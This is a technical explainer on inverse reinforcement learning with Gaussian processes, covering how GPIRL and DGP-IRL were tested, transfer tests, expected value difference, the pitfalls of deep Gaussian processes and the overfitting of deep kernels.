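Park and Collins's rule instead scores each question by how much it would reduce uncertainty across a set of settings whose ranking is still in doubt. To calculate this, it simulates the possible outcomes and answers, updates both models for each one, and averages the reduction. The system can therefore choose a question that improves its predictions of outcomes if this will make later questions about the reward more useful.

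A linear reward levelled off above 10% error, while the Gaussian process kept improving. Leaving out an outcome that the user cared about did far more damage than including an irrelevant one. This fits with the fact that a kernel treats states as identical if they differ only in a feature it has no access to. After 1,000 questions, the error was between 6.4% and 7.7% for four kinds of simulated user, three of which did not match the kernel's assumptions.

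Park and Collins have not yet tested the system on people. They assume about two minutes per question, so 413 questions would take almost 14 hours. Many of those questions are used to distinguish nearly equal options. When the test included only pairs with a moderate or large difference in reward, about 50 questions were enough, which would take less than two hours with the device.

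## Testing the learned reward in new environments

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL in simulations, where they knew the true reward and could measure how well an agent would do with the learned one. They measured this in the environment that supplied the demonstrations and in new environments without demonstrations. The new environments are a better test of whether a method found the right features.

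### Expected value difference

Their score, the expected value difference, is the amount of true reward that an agent loses by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi^*\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t)\,\middle|\,\hat\pi\right]$$

Both totals are measured with the true reward $r$. The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for $r$, and $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the learned reward. A score of 0 means that $\hat\pi$ earns as much true reward as $\pi^*$.

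Suppose a driver picks a speed at every step, and police are near in a fifth of the steps whatever the driver does. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 on the open road and −1 near the police, and driving slowly earns 0. The best policy slows down only near the police and earns 0.8 per step on average, or 8 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent whose learned reward makes it always drive fast earns 0.6 per step on average, or 6 in total, so its expected value difference is 2.

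The score depends on the scale of the true reward. If every true reward were twice as large, always driving fast would lose 4 instead of 2. We can instead compare this loss with that of a random policy. In the example, choosing speeds at random earns 3 and so loses 5, so always driving fast loses 40% as much as random choice. This percentage stays the same if we rescale the true reward or add a constant to it.

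Because the score compares policies, it ignores the size of the learned rewards. In the collapsed fit described earlier, the rewards of two destinations differed by only 0.0008. An agent that maximises reward would still choose the better destination every time, so the fit would get a perfect score of 0. Its soft policy, however, chooses between the two almost at random. Measuring the probability of held-out demonstrations would reveal this problem.

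Levine and colleagues scored the optimal deterministic policy for each learned reward, because scoring soft policies would have been unfair to methods that do not assume them. The score also depends on where paths start. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, average the loss over every possible starting state, so mistakes far from the demonstrations count as much as mistakes near them.

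### The transfer test

Suppose that on the training road, all the police ride motorcycles and nobody else does. A reward that penalises fast driving near motorcycles then leads to perfect behaviour. On a new road, the police drive cars and only civilians ride motorcycles. Police cars and motorcycles are each nearby in a fifth of the steps, independently of each other. An agent with the motorcycle reward slows down for civilian riders and speeds past the police. The table gives the expected value difference on both roads.

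| What the learned reward penalises | Training road | New road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast driving near police | 0 | 0 |
| Fast driving near motorcycles | 0 | 3.2 |
| Nothing, so the agent always drives fast | 2 | 2 |

The motorcycle reward scores the same as the true reward on the training road, but on the new road it does worse than a reward that ignores the police.

A transfer test checks for such failures. After fitting the reward in one environment, the tester measures the features of every state in a new one, predicts the rewards from those features, finds the optimal policy for those rewards and calculates its expected value difference. The tester uses no demonstrations from the new environment and does not refit anything.

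Levine and colleagues tested each learned reward in its training environment and in four new random ones, repeating every test eight times. Their poster, however, gives ten new environments for objectworld. Later work, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, also reports scores in new worlds without demonstrations.

A transfer test can detect that a reward relies on the wrong feature only if that feature and the right one sometimes occur separately in the new environments. If the simulator put the police on motorcycles on every road it generated, a reward based on motorcycles instead of police would pass every transfer test on those roads.

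### The methods GPIRL competed against

The main comparison was with three methods:

- **MaxEnt**, the maximum-entropy method, combines GPIRL's soft policy with a weighted sum of features, so it cannot represent a reward that depends on a combination of them.
- **MaxEnt/Lp** adds a Laplace prior, which pushes the weights of unneeded features towards zero. This helps with irrelevant features, but the reward is still linear.
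- **FIRL** joins yes-or-no features with logical operations, so it can represent combinations. Its weakness is the assumption of an optimal demonstrator, which led to the overcomplicated rewards mentioned earlier.

FIRL needs yes-or-no features, so Levine and colleagues left it out of the tests with continuous features. They also ran five other methods, including Abbeel and Ng's. These did consistently worse than the main four, so their results appear only in the supplementary tables.

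### Objectworld

Objectworld is a square grid with coloured objects scattered at random. In the main tests it measured 32 by 32 cells. The agent can step in any of four directions or stay where it is, and each action has a 30% chance of sending it in a different random direction. Every object has an inner colour and an outer colour. The reward depends on two of the outer colours:

| Within 3 cells of outer colour 1 | Within 2 cells of outer colour 2 | Reward |
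|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | No | Negative |
| No | Either | Zero |

Being near colour 2 therefore matters only near colour 1, just as driving fast is bad only near the police. The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors that do not affect the reward.

With $C$ possible colours, the continuous version has $2C$ features, each giving the distance to the nearest object with a particular inner or outer colour. The discrete version has 32 yes-or-no features for each distance, as in the earlier discussion of kernels. Levine and colleagues generated eight-step demonstrations from the soft policy for the true reward, and varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 128.

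The paper shows the scores only in graphs, so values read from them are approximate, but the main differences are large. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that produced behaviour as good as the true reward produces, in both the training and the transfer environments. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 actions and can visit at most an eighth of the 1,024 cells, so the kernel supplied most of the rewards even in the training environment.

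MaxEnt and FIRL also improved with more demonstrations but remained behind GPIRL. The Laplace prior improved MaxEnt, but it still did worse than GPIRL. Switching from discrete to continuous features made MaxEnt worse, while GPIRL's accuracy stayed about the same. One reason is that a weighted sum of yes-or-no features can form a step at any distance, whereas a single weight on a continuous distance can only make the reward change linearly.

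Levine and colleagues then fixed the number of demonstrations at 32 and raised the number of colours from 2 to 12. With 12 colours, only two of the 24 distances matter, and the discrete version has 768 features. The demonstrations contain 256 actions, so GPIRL had to learn three times as many feature weights as it had actions. It still performed well, probably because of its sparsity penalty, and the irrelevant distances hurt it less than they hurt the other methods.

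### Highway driving

The second environment was a three-lane highway, 64 car-lengths long, where all the other vehicles moved at the same constant speed. The agent could change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. Each of the other vehicles was either a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The features included the agent's speed and lane, and the distances to the nearest vehicle of each kind ahead and behind. These distances were measured separately for the agent's lane, the lane on each side and any lane.

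The true reward followed the police rule given earlier: go as fast as possible, but no faster than double the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. Levine and colleagues also tried a rule against speeding in the rightmost lane and got similar results.

The first tests used between 2 and 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each. With discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training road, but much better on new roads. The other methods had therefore learned rewards that worked on the training road but depended on the wrong features.

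A weighted sum can do this because one road has only a limited number of situations. For instance, if a civilian car happens to be just ahead of a patrol car, a penalty for being a certain distance behind a civilian car will discourage speeding in the right place. Dozens of yes-or-no distance features allow many such coincidences, most of which disappear when the vehicles move. With continuous features, the linear methods had trouble even on the training road.

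A person trying to follow the police rule provided the human demonstrations, and the tests used between 2 and 16 of them. GPIRL again recovered the intended behaviour more accurately than the other methods. Of the learned reward maps the paper shows for top speed, GPIRL's most closely resembles the true one, with penalties for speeding near police vehicles.

The true reward in this test is the assigned rule, so the score measures whether a method recovered what the person was asked to do. The score would penalize a method for correctly learning the person's own habits, such as keeping to the middle lane. According to the poster, the reference policy for these scores was also the soft policy for the true reward. A soft policy earns less reward than the optimal one, so the human scores cannot be compared directly with the synthetic ones.

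### What the experiments leave untested

The 2011 experiments are good evidence that GPIRL can find a nonlinear reward when the right features are available. They are weaker evidence that a modeller should prefer it on an ordinary problem, because Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. The environments were also small. A road of 64 car-lengths with three lanes and four speeds has 768 combinations of position, lane and speed. Levine and colleagues also gave every method the exact transition probabilities.

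The features also made the problem easier because they included the exact distances that determine the reward, so each method only had to pick them out and combine them. A real driver may respond to whether a patrol car is visible, and if the recordings contain only distances, no weighting of the features will be quite right. Adding distractors doesn't test how the methods handle missing features, because the right ones are still present.

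The synthetic demonstrations came from the soft policy that GPIRL and MaxEnt both assume. This gave both an advantage over FIRL, though it can't explain GPIRL's lead over MaxEnt. Choi and Kim reran the published GPIRL code on objectworld. It did about as well as their own method when the demonstrations were optimal, but worse when the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. Such a demonstrator makes serious mistakes as readily as harmless ones, whereas a soft policy rarely makes serious ones. Choi and Kim suspect that their likelihood handles noise better, but it also makes serious mistakes exponentially unlikely, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

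Objectworld's transfer test moves the objects but leaves the effects of actions unchanged. A learned reward that passes this test may still fail when actions have different effects, such as on an icy road. Suppose a driver reaches a junction with two side roads, and every action that leads to either road has an equal chance of reaching each one. Rewards of 1 and 0 for the two roads then explain the driver's choices exactly as well as rewards of 0 and 1, because both average 0.5. If the junction changes so that those actions reach the first road 90% of the time, the average reward becomes 0.9 under the first pair and 0.1 under the second.

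*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, when rewards can depend on where an action leads, even complete knowledge of the demonstrator's behaviour cannot guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies under different transition probabilities. This holds for a wide class of demonstrator models. In GPIRL, shared features can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, if the two side roads have the same features, they must have the same reward.

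A more dependable solution is to observe experts in sufficiently different environments, as in Cao and colleagues' result. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends guarantees of this kind from complete policies to recorded demonstrations. It also gives a condition under which a single expert is enough for small changes in the transition probabilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by choosing where to collect them. The method first cycles through all available sets of transition probabilities to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations under whichever set would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Its guarantee covers any transition probabilities, and the rate at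 which the error shrinks does not depend on how many sets are available.

### When nobody knows the true reward

Outside a simulator, there is usually no true reward to compare with, so testers cannot compute the expected value difference. They can instead compare the learned behaviour with demonstrations not used in training, as Levine and Koltun did with three driving styles. The result depends heavily on which statistics the testers choose.

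*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) gives an example from an earlier highway test in which the expert avoided speeding in the right-hand lane. MMP is a linear method that searches for a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than the alternatives by a margin. MMPBoost adds features built by classifiers. The version of MMPBoost in the table started with one feature, which indicated whether the car was driving at the speed of traffic. Feature distance measures how far the policy's average features are from the expert's. Speeds are multiples of the speed of traffic.

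| Policy | Actions mispredicted | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, one starting feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

MMPBoost matched the expert's average speed to three decimal places, but videos showed it sometimes speeding in the right-hand lane. Average speed alone would have made it look better than FIRL. The share of mispredicted actions is also misleading, because it puts MMP only four percentage points behind FIRL even though MMP drove less than half as fast. A direct measure of rule-breaking, such as the share of time spent speeding in the right-hand lane, would have been more informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* includes one such measure, the probability of speeding, in its highway test.

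A simple baseline also helps to put an accuracy figure in context. Choi and Kim predicted the routes of San Francisco taxi drivers from 500 recorded trips covering 1,137 miles. Their method predicted 86.3% of the choices at intersections correctly, but taking the shortest path predicted 77.1%. Measured by the share of the distance driven on the correct roads, their method scored 48.7% and the shortest path scored 32.9%. This measure is stricter because one wrong turn can put a long stretch of the predicted route on the wrong roads.

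### A test procedure

1. **Hold out whole environments.** Use some new environments to choose the kernel and other settings, and keep the rest for the final test. Make sure that they separate features that vary together in the demonstrations. If the reward will guide an agent whose actions have different effects, include environments with those effects.

2. **Score the reward in both places.** Where the true reward is known, divide the expected value difference by that of a random policy, and compare the training and transfer results. A good training score with a poor transfer score suggests that the reward depends on the wrong features. Check the probability of held-out demonstrations as well, since the expected value difference can miss a collapsed fit.

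3. **Add distractor features and refit.** Random numbers are a start, but realistic distractors are a harder test. One way to make them is to copy the features of a different environment, so that they have plausible values but no connection to the rewards. The transfer score should barely change.

4. **Shuffle one feature at a time.** Without refitting, randomly reassign the feature's values among the states of a new environment, predict the rewards again and find the new optimal policy. In the driving example, shuffling police proximity under the correct reward raises the loss from 0 to 3.2, while shuffling motorcycle proximity leaves it at 0. Shuffle closely related features together, because one can otherwise stand in for the other.

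5. **Shuffle all the features before fitting.** Give each state another state's complete set of features, then fit the reward from scratch. The features now contain no useful information about the reward, so the transfer score should be about as bad as a random policy's. If the training score remains good, the model is flexible enough to memorise individual states, and its ordinary training score means little.

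6. **Compare behaviour if the true reward is unknown.** Start the learned policy from the same states as held-out human demonstrations and compare several statistics, including at least one for each rule that the demonstrator is supposed to follow. Calculate the same statistics for a simple baseline and for a second set of human demonstrations. The difference between the two human sets shows how close a match it is reasonable to expect.

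## Adding layers when distance between features misleads

Under GPIRL's kernel, states with similar features are likely to have similar rewards. Feature weights can change how much each feature contributes to the distance between two states, but this doesn't help when states close together in feature space have opposite rewards and distant ones have the same reward. DGP-IRL addresses this by learning new features and applying the kernel to them.

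### The binary world

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduced Binaryworld, a test with this property. Each cell of a grid is randomly blue or red. A state has nine yes-or-no features, which give the colours of the cell and its eight neighbours. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise.

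Changing one red cell to blue can therefore turn a reward of +1 into −1, while two states with a reward of +1 can differ in eight of their nine cells. Of the 512 possible colour patterns, 126 have a reward of +1 and 126 have −1. The table gives the average reward of all patterns at a given distance from any pattern with four blue cells. The last column is the correlation under the ARD kernel when every feature has a weight of 1.

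| Cells that differ | Average reward | Kernel correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.56 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.48 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 9 | −1.00 | 0.01 |

The average reward changes sign with every extra cell, but the kernel's correlations are all positive and shrink steadily.

More nearby data can make the prediction worse. Suppose we know the rewards of all nine patterns that differ by one cell from a pattern with four blue cells. Five of them have a reward of −1 and four have a reward of 0. With an overall variance of 1, the Gaussian process predicts a reward of −0.77 for the pattern with four blue cells, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Its true reward is +1, more than four standard deviations above the prediction.

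Learning the feature weights doesn't solve this, because all nine cells matter equally. A weight of zero on one cell would make the model treat some patterns as identical even though one has a reward of +1 and the other −1. Raising all nine weights to 10 lowers the correlation between neighbouring patterns to 0.007, which removes the false similarity but leaves the model with almost no basis for predicting the rewards of patterns missing from the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that GPIRL then needs enough demonstrations to estimate the reward of every possible combination of features.

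A 12-by-12 grid has 144 states, so it can contain at most 28% of the possible patterns. Even if the demonstrations visit every state, roughly three-quarters of the states in a new random world will have patterns absent from training. GPIRL can therefore learn good rewards for the training world by learning each pattern separately, and still do badly in a transfer test.

The number of blue cells would be a much better feature. Patterns with four or five blue cells make up about half of all states, so even a small world has plenty of examples of both. Suppose the kernel uses only this count, with a weight of 4, and the inducing points are at counts of 3, 4, 5 and 6, with rewards of 0, 1, −1 and 0. The posterior mean is then within 0.03 of the right reward for all 512 patterns.

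A modeller who suspected that the count mattered could add it to the features and use GPIRL. The full-matrix kernel mentioned earlier could also capture the count, since a matrix with the same number in every entry measures the squared difference between two counts. For nine features, this means learning 45 numbers instead of nine weights. Binary world therefore shows that separate feature weights are not enough, but it doesn't show that the new features have to be nonlinear.

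### Two stacked Gaussian processes

DGP-IRL learns the features and the reward at the same time. It is a deep Gaussian process, which Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks*, define as a composition of functions drawn from Gaussian-process priors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* uses two layers, which we can call the feature layer and the reward layer:

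1. The feature layer maps a state's measured features $x$ to $q$ latent features, $b_1(x), \dots, b_q(x)$. Each latent feature has its own Gaussian process.
2. The model adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ to each latent feature. Call the noisy latent features $h$.
3. The reward layer, another Gaussian process, maps $h$ to the reward $r$.
4. The rewards of all the states determine the soft policy, which gives the probability of the demonstrated actions.

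In the binary world, a single latent feature could be the count of blue cells. The feature layer would only have to learn a smooth function that rises by the same amount for each blue cell. The reward layer would still have to learn a sharp change between four and five blue cells, but in one dimension instead of nine.

Each layer has its own inducing points. The feature layer's inducing points have locations $X_v$ in the space of measured features, and the model learns their latent features $v$. In the binary world, each location would be a pattern of nine colours, and its latent feature might be the count. The reward layer's inducing points have locations $H_u$ in the latent space and rewards $u$. For example, one might be located at a count of 4 and have a reward of 1.

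Ten patterns, such as the all-red pattern and the nine with a single blue cell, are enough to determine a linear function of nine cells. With the four inducing points from the count example, the model could need only 14 learned values instead of a separate reward for each of 512 patterns. The optimiser still has to find these values from the demonstrated actions, without observing any counts or rewards.

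The reward of a state follows from two posterior means, one after the other. For the states in the training environment, the latent features and rewards are

$$\hat h_j = A\,m_j, \qquad \hat r = K_{ru}^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\hat u$$

where $m_j$ is the best estimate of latent feature $j$ at the inducing points of the feature layer, and $\hat u$ is the best estimate of the inducing rewards. The matrix $A$ does the same job as $K_{ru}^\top K_{uu}^{-1}$, but with the feature layer's kernel. The second formula is the one GPIRL uses, except that the kernel now compares latent features.

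The paper's example kernel has one scale shared by all features instead of a separate weight for each. This is no disadvantage in a setting like binary world, where all the features matter equally. On a highway with dozens of irrelevant distances, the feature layer would have to learn to ignore them without separate weights. A modeller could use an ARD kernel in the feature layer, but its weights would show which measurements affect the latent features, not which ones affect the reward, since a measurement could strongly affect a latent feature that has little effect on the reward. Anyone interpreting the weights should also check which kernel the released code uses.

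### Why the usual inference fails

Andreas Damianou, who co-created DGP-IRL, and Neil Lawrence introduced deep Gaussian processes in 2013, along with a variational method for fitting them. The method averages the log likelihood over the uncertain function values. This is manageable in ordinary regression because the log likelihood of an observation $y$ depends on the squared error $(y - f)^2$. If $f$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the average squared error is $(y-\mu)^2 + \tau^2$. When the inputs to a layer are also Gaussian, common kernels such as the squared exponential have formulas for their average values.

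Demonstrations do not include an observed $y$, and, as in GPIRL, the average soft value over uncertain rewards has no closed-form formula. Uncertain latent features make this average even harder to compute, because they change the kernel values that determine the rewards.

DGP-IRL avoids these averages by treating some of the unknowns as exact. It makes four choices:

- The conditional variance of the rewards is zero once the latent features and inducing rewards are known, as in GPIRL.
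- The inducing rewards have a point estimate, $\hat u$.
- The noisy latent features have point estimates, $\hat h_j$, which equal the predictions of the feature layer.
- The latent values at the feature layer's inducing points have Gaussian distributions with means $m_j$ and covariance matrices $G_j$. The noise-free latent features keep their usual conditional distribution given these values.

With $n$ states, the objective is then

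$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \log P(D \mid \hat r) + \log \mathcal{N}(\hat u \mid 0, K_{uu}) - \sum_{j=1}^{q} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(m_j, G_j)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, K_{vv})\big) \\ &- \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\operatorname{tr}\big(S + A\,G_j A^\top\big) - \frac{nq}{2}\log(2\pi s^2)\end{aligned}$$

where $K_{vv}$ is the kernel matrix for the feature layer's inducing points and $S$ is the covariance of a latent feature that those points leave unexplained.

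The demonstration term, $\log P(D \mid \hat r)$, requires solving for the soft policy, as in GPIRL, so the extra layer does not reduce that computation.

The next term is GPIRL's prior on the inducing rewards, applied in the latent space. If patterns with four and five blue cells have nearly the same latent features, giving them opposite rewards incurs a large penalty. The optimiser can reduce this penalty by moving the patterns apart in the latent space, which is how the demonstrations affect the learned features.

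Similarly, the Kullback–Leibler term keeps the feature layer's latent values close to their prior, so the optimiser can give two similar patterns very different latent features only if this improves the other terms enough.

The trace term penalises uncertainty in the noise-free latent features. $S$ is large when the feature layer's inducing points cover the states poorly, so this term acts like the coverage penalty in variational regression. The trace also includes uncertainty about the latent values at those points. The last term is the normalising constant of the noise distribution.

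### How much of the model is Bayesian

The paper describes its treatment of the feature space as approximately Bayesian and as a guard against overfitting. Both descriptions fit the feature layer better than the reward layer, where the method learns only a single best estimate of each inducing reward.

Even in the feature layer, the uncertainty has little to do with the demonstrations. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to $G_j$ to zero gives

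$$G_j = \left(K_{vv}^{-1} + \frac{1}{s^2}A^\top A\right)^{-1}$$

The demonstrated actions do not appear in this formula and can affect $G_j$ only through the kernel settings, the inducing locations or $s^2$. The formula gives the covariance we would have after measuring the latent feature in every state with noise of variance $s^2$. For example, suppose there is one inducing point with a prior variance of 1, and 100 states share its features. With $s^2 = 1$, the variance of its latent value is 1/101, or about 0.01, whether the demonstrator made ten choices or ten thousand.

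For a new state, DGP-IRL predicts the latent features from the means $m_j$ and the reward from $\hat u$, without passing the covariance $G_j$ on to the reward. We could calculate a conditional variance for the reward layer afterwards, but it would leave out uncertainty about the latent features and inducing rewards, and the possibility that quite different latent features explain the demonstrations equally well. Switching from GPIRL to DGP-IRL would therefore not help a planner that needs a cautious estimate in unfamiliar states.

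With point estimates, the objective above is also no longer strictly a lower bound on the log probability of the demonstrations. A variational lower bound includes the entropy of the approximate distribution, which is minus infinity for a point estimate of a continuous quantity, and the formula leaves those entropies out.

Suppose we halve every latent feature and the reward layer's length scale, and divide the feature layer's variance and $s^2$ by four. The rewards stay the same, and so does every term of the objective except the last, which rises by $nq\log 2$. With 144 states and two latent features, the objective rises by about 200 without any change in the predictions. Repeating the step raises it again, so the objective has no maximum if all these settings are free. Fixing $s^2$ or the scale of the latent features prevents this.

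The prior on $\hat u$ allows the same collapse as in GPIRL, and the optimiser can now also cause it by moving the reward layer's inducing points on top of one another. An implementation has to limit this, for example by adding a small constant to the diagonal of $K_{uu}$.

Duvenaud and colleagues mention that an approximation to the marginal likelihood can be used to tune a deep Gaussian process's architecture automatically, without cross-validation. DGP-IRL's objective is not reliable enough for that, because each additional latent feature changes the normalising term by an amount that depends on that feature's arbitrary scale. The probability of held-out demonstrations is a safer guide to the number of latent features, and the transfer score is better still if the true reward is available.

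### Tests on three simulated tasks

The paper compares DGP-IRL with GPIRL and with linear methods, including MaxEnt and MMP, on three tasks. It scores them by expected value difference and reports the results only in graphs. The objectworld and highway tasks differ from the 2011 versions, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of Levine and colleagues.

| Task | Reward | Difference from the 2011 task | Transfer test |
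|---|---|---|---|
| Objectworld | +1 within one step of a red object and three of a blue one, −1 near the blue one only, 0 elsewhere | The smaller radius is one step instead of two | Yes |
| Binary world | +1 for four blue cells, −1 for five, 0 otherwise | Not one of the 2011 tasks | Yes |
| Highway | Favours speed, but not above twice the speed of traffic near police | Top speed is three times the speed of traffic instead of four | No |

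In objectworld, a single kernel is a reasonable choice because the reward is constant over large regions and changes sharply at only two distances. DGP-IRL still outperforms GPIRL there, which suggests that learned features can help with thresholds too. GPIRL's warped kernel also rescales each feature nonlinearly, but DGP-IRL's feature layer can combine several measurements into one feature.

Binary world is the clearest test of the extra layer. GPIRL did acceptably in the training world but worse in new ones, while DGP-IRL did better than GPIRL in both. We would expect this if GPIRL had learned the rewards of individual patterns and DGP-IRL had learned something close to the count. The paper's plots support this explanation, since states with different rewards are mixed together in the original feature space but form separate clusters in the latent space.

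Wulfmeier and colleagues' earlier results show the same weakness in GPIRL. Their demonstrations came from an optimal policy, with 30% of the actions replaced by random ones. In an example with 128 demonstrations, GPIRL recovered the correct reward for some states whose patterns it had encountered, but its rewards for new patterns were inaccurate and the overall reward map was too smooth. Choi and Kim's method, which builds features from logical conjunctions, also performed poorly. One conjunction can describe an exact pattern of colours, but describing "any four of the nine" takes 126. Wulfmeier and colleagues' proposed neural-network reward did much better.

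The released code, *dgp irl*, includes a binary-world example on a 12-by-12 grid with eight demonstrations of 144 steps each. That makes 1,152 actions in a world with 144 states, or an average of eight per state, although the paths may not visit the states evenly. Because each demonstration is long, having few of them doesn't necessarily mean having little data. The code runs on the toolkit that Levine and colleagues released for their own experiments, which makes it easier to compare the methods on the same simulated worlds.

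On the highway, both Gaussian-process methods did better than the linear ones. DGP-IRL came closest to the optimal policy, and its policy was the least likely to speed near the police. But there was no transfer test, so it isn't clear whether DGP-IRL had found a better reward or only fitted that road more closely. In the 2011 highway test, training scores predicted poorly how well a reward transferred.

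The results are good evidence that a learned feature layer helps when a reward depends on a simple combination of many features, but weaker evidence about how often real rewards have this form. A more informative comparison would include GPIRL with a full-matrix kernel, which can represent the count without a second Gaussian process. If this version matched DGP-IRL in binary world but did worse elsewhere, that would show where nonlinear latent features are worth the extra fitting.

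Searches for the paper's title turn up no independent replication. Later work may have developed the idea under another name, but the published evidence for this algorithm still appears to come mainly from its original three tasks.

### Why more layers can make the model worse

Even if one extra layer helps, adding several more can fail, as Duvenaud and colleagues show. The slope of a composition of functions is the product of the slopes of its layers. For a squared exponential kernel with variance $\sigma^2$ and length scale $w$, the slope of one layer is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2/w^2$. If $\sigma^2/w^2 = \pi/2$, the average size of the slope is 1 at any depth, but its geometric mean falls to 0.44 after two layers and 0.017 after ten. A typical function from the ten-layer prior is therefore almost flat nearly everywhere, with a few very steep jumps.

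With several features, deep compositions also lose directions of variation. Duvenaud and colleagues simulated priors with two and six layers, using five inputs and five outputs per layer, and found that at six layers the output tended to respond strongly to changes in only one direction. If a reward depends on both speed and distance to the police, such a stack may keep only one combination of the two. Later layers can't recover the lost information, because states with the same latent features must receive the same reward.

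In binary world, the feature layer should lose directions of variation, since it has to reduce nine colours to one count. But the prior loses them at random, before any demonstrations have shown which ones matter. The loss is slower in wide layers, and in the simulations, functions with more than 100 features per layer kept many directions for hundreds of layers. DGP-IRL has only two layers, so the problem should be mild there, but it is still a reason not to add layers routinely.

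*How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (2017) shows that the whole function approaches a constant as layers are added if $m\sigma^2/w^2 < 1$, where each layer has $m$ outputs, variance $\sigma^2$ and length scale $w$. Each layer multiplies the expected squared distance between two points by at most $m\sigma^2/w^2$. With two outputs, a variance of 1 and a length scale of 2, this factor is 0.5, so ten layers reduce the expected squared distance to less than 0.1% of its starting value. A long length scale makes each layer smooth, but stacking such layers can give all states nearly the same output.

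The solution that Duvenaud and colleagues propose, following a suggestion by Radford Neal, is to give the original inputs to every layer:

$$f^{(\ell)}_C(x) = f^{(\ell)}\big(f^{(\ell-1)}_C(x),\, x\big)$$

In their simulations, even a 50-layer model of this kind stayed sensitive to several directions of variation. Later theoretical work conjectured that such connections prevent the collapse to a constant. *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) proves this for a general class of models.

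In DGP-IRL, this would mean giving the reward layer both the latent and the measured features. It could then combine a latent count with, for example, the exact distance to a police car, even if the feature layer had not preserved that distance. But the measured features would also bring back the original problem, because two binary-world states with the same count would again look different if their cells were coloured differently. The reward layer would need a separate weight for each feature so that it could ignore the nine colours once the count was available.

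Another solution is to change the prior mean of the feature layer. *Thin and Deep Gaussian Processes* (2023) shows that the correlations between all points approach 1 as more zero-mean layers are added, and that a linear mean function prevents this. The latent features then start as a linear function of the measurements, and the Gaussian process only has to learn the departures from it. This would suit binary world particularly well, because the count is linear in the measurements.

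### Learned features can overfit

Deep kernel learning is a related approach that replaces the feature layer with a neural network $g_\phi$ and applies an ordinary kernel to its outputs:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = k\big(g_\phi(x),\, g_\phi(x')\big)$$

The optimiser fits the network's weights $\phi$ as kernel hyperparameters, together with the variance and length scales. DGP-IRL's predictions have the same form, because its point estimates turn the feature layer into a fixed function of the measurements. The main difference is that DGP-IRL places a Gaussian-process prior on this function, whereas a network's weights have no prior unless the modeller adds one.

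In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found that deep kernels can overfit badly even though the marginal likelihood is supposed to penalise unnecessary complexity. In one test, they fitted 200 data points with a single input, using a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units that produced two features for a squared exponential kernel. The fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated very poorly. An ordinary squared exponential kernel gave a smooth fit, and the same kind of network trained without a Gaussian process overfitted less. Five random starting points also led to different final likelihoods and noticeably different fits.

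The overfitting has been attributed to excessive correlation between points. When the kernel's overall variance is learned, the data-fit term of the log marginal likelihood always equals $-N/2$ at the optimum, where $N$ is the number of observations. Only the determinant term then differs between fitted kernels, and it improves as points become more correlated. In the overfitted model, the correlations were close to 1 across the whole input range. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) concludes that a deep kernel can overfit a small data set while appearing to have low complexity.

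*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025), written by the method's inventors, disputes the explanation. It points out that the best overall variance depends on the data and on all the other kernel settings, so this variance still contains a data-fit term. Without this term, an ordinary squared exponential kernel would always learn a very long length scale and fit nearly straight lines, which it does not do in practice.

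For two noise-free observations with values 1 and −1, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.99 lowers the log marginal likelihood by 2.65, even when we choose the best variance for each correlation. If both values are 1, the same change raises it by 2.65. So the objective favours high correlation only between points with similar values, as Wilson and colleagues argue. But the model can still overfit, because a flexible network can rearrange the inputs until points with similar noisy values lie close together. The reply doesn't explain the jagged fit, and it acknowledges that the marginal likelihood can fail to match how well a model generalises.

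The hidden data-fit term protects less in GPIRL and DGP-IRL because the optimiser can fit the rewards at the inducing points to the kernel by making them similar to one another, as in the collapse described earlier.

Learned features can also pick up coincidences, as the linear methods did on the highway. If the demonstrator in one binary world happens to avoid an area where the top-left cells are mostly blue, a flexible feature layer could separate those states from the rest and assign them a low reward, regardless of how many blue cells they have in total.

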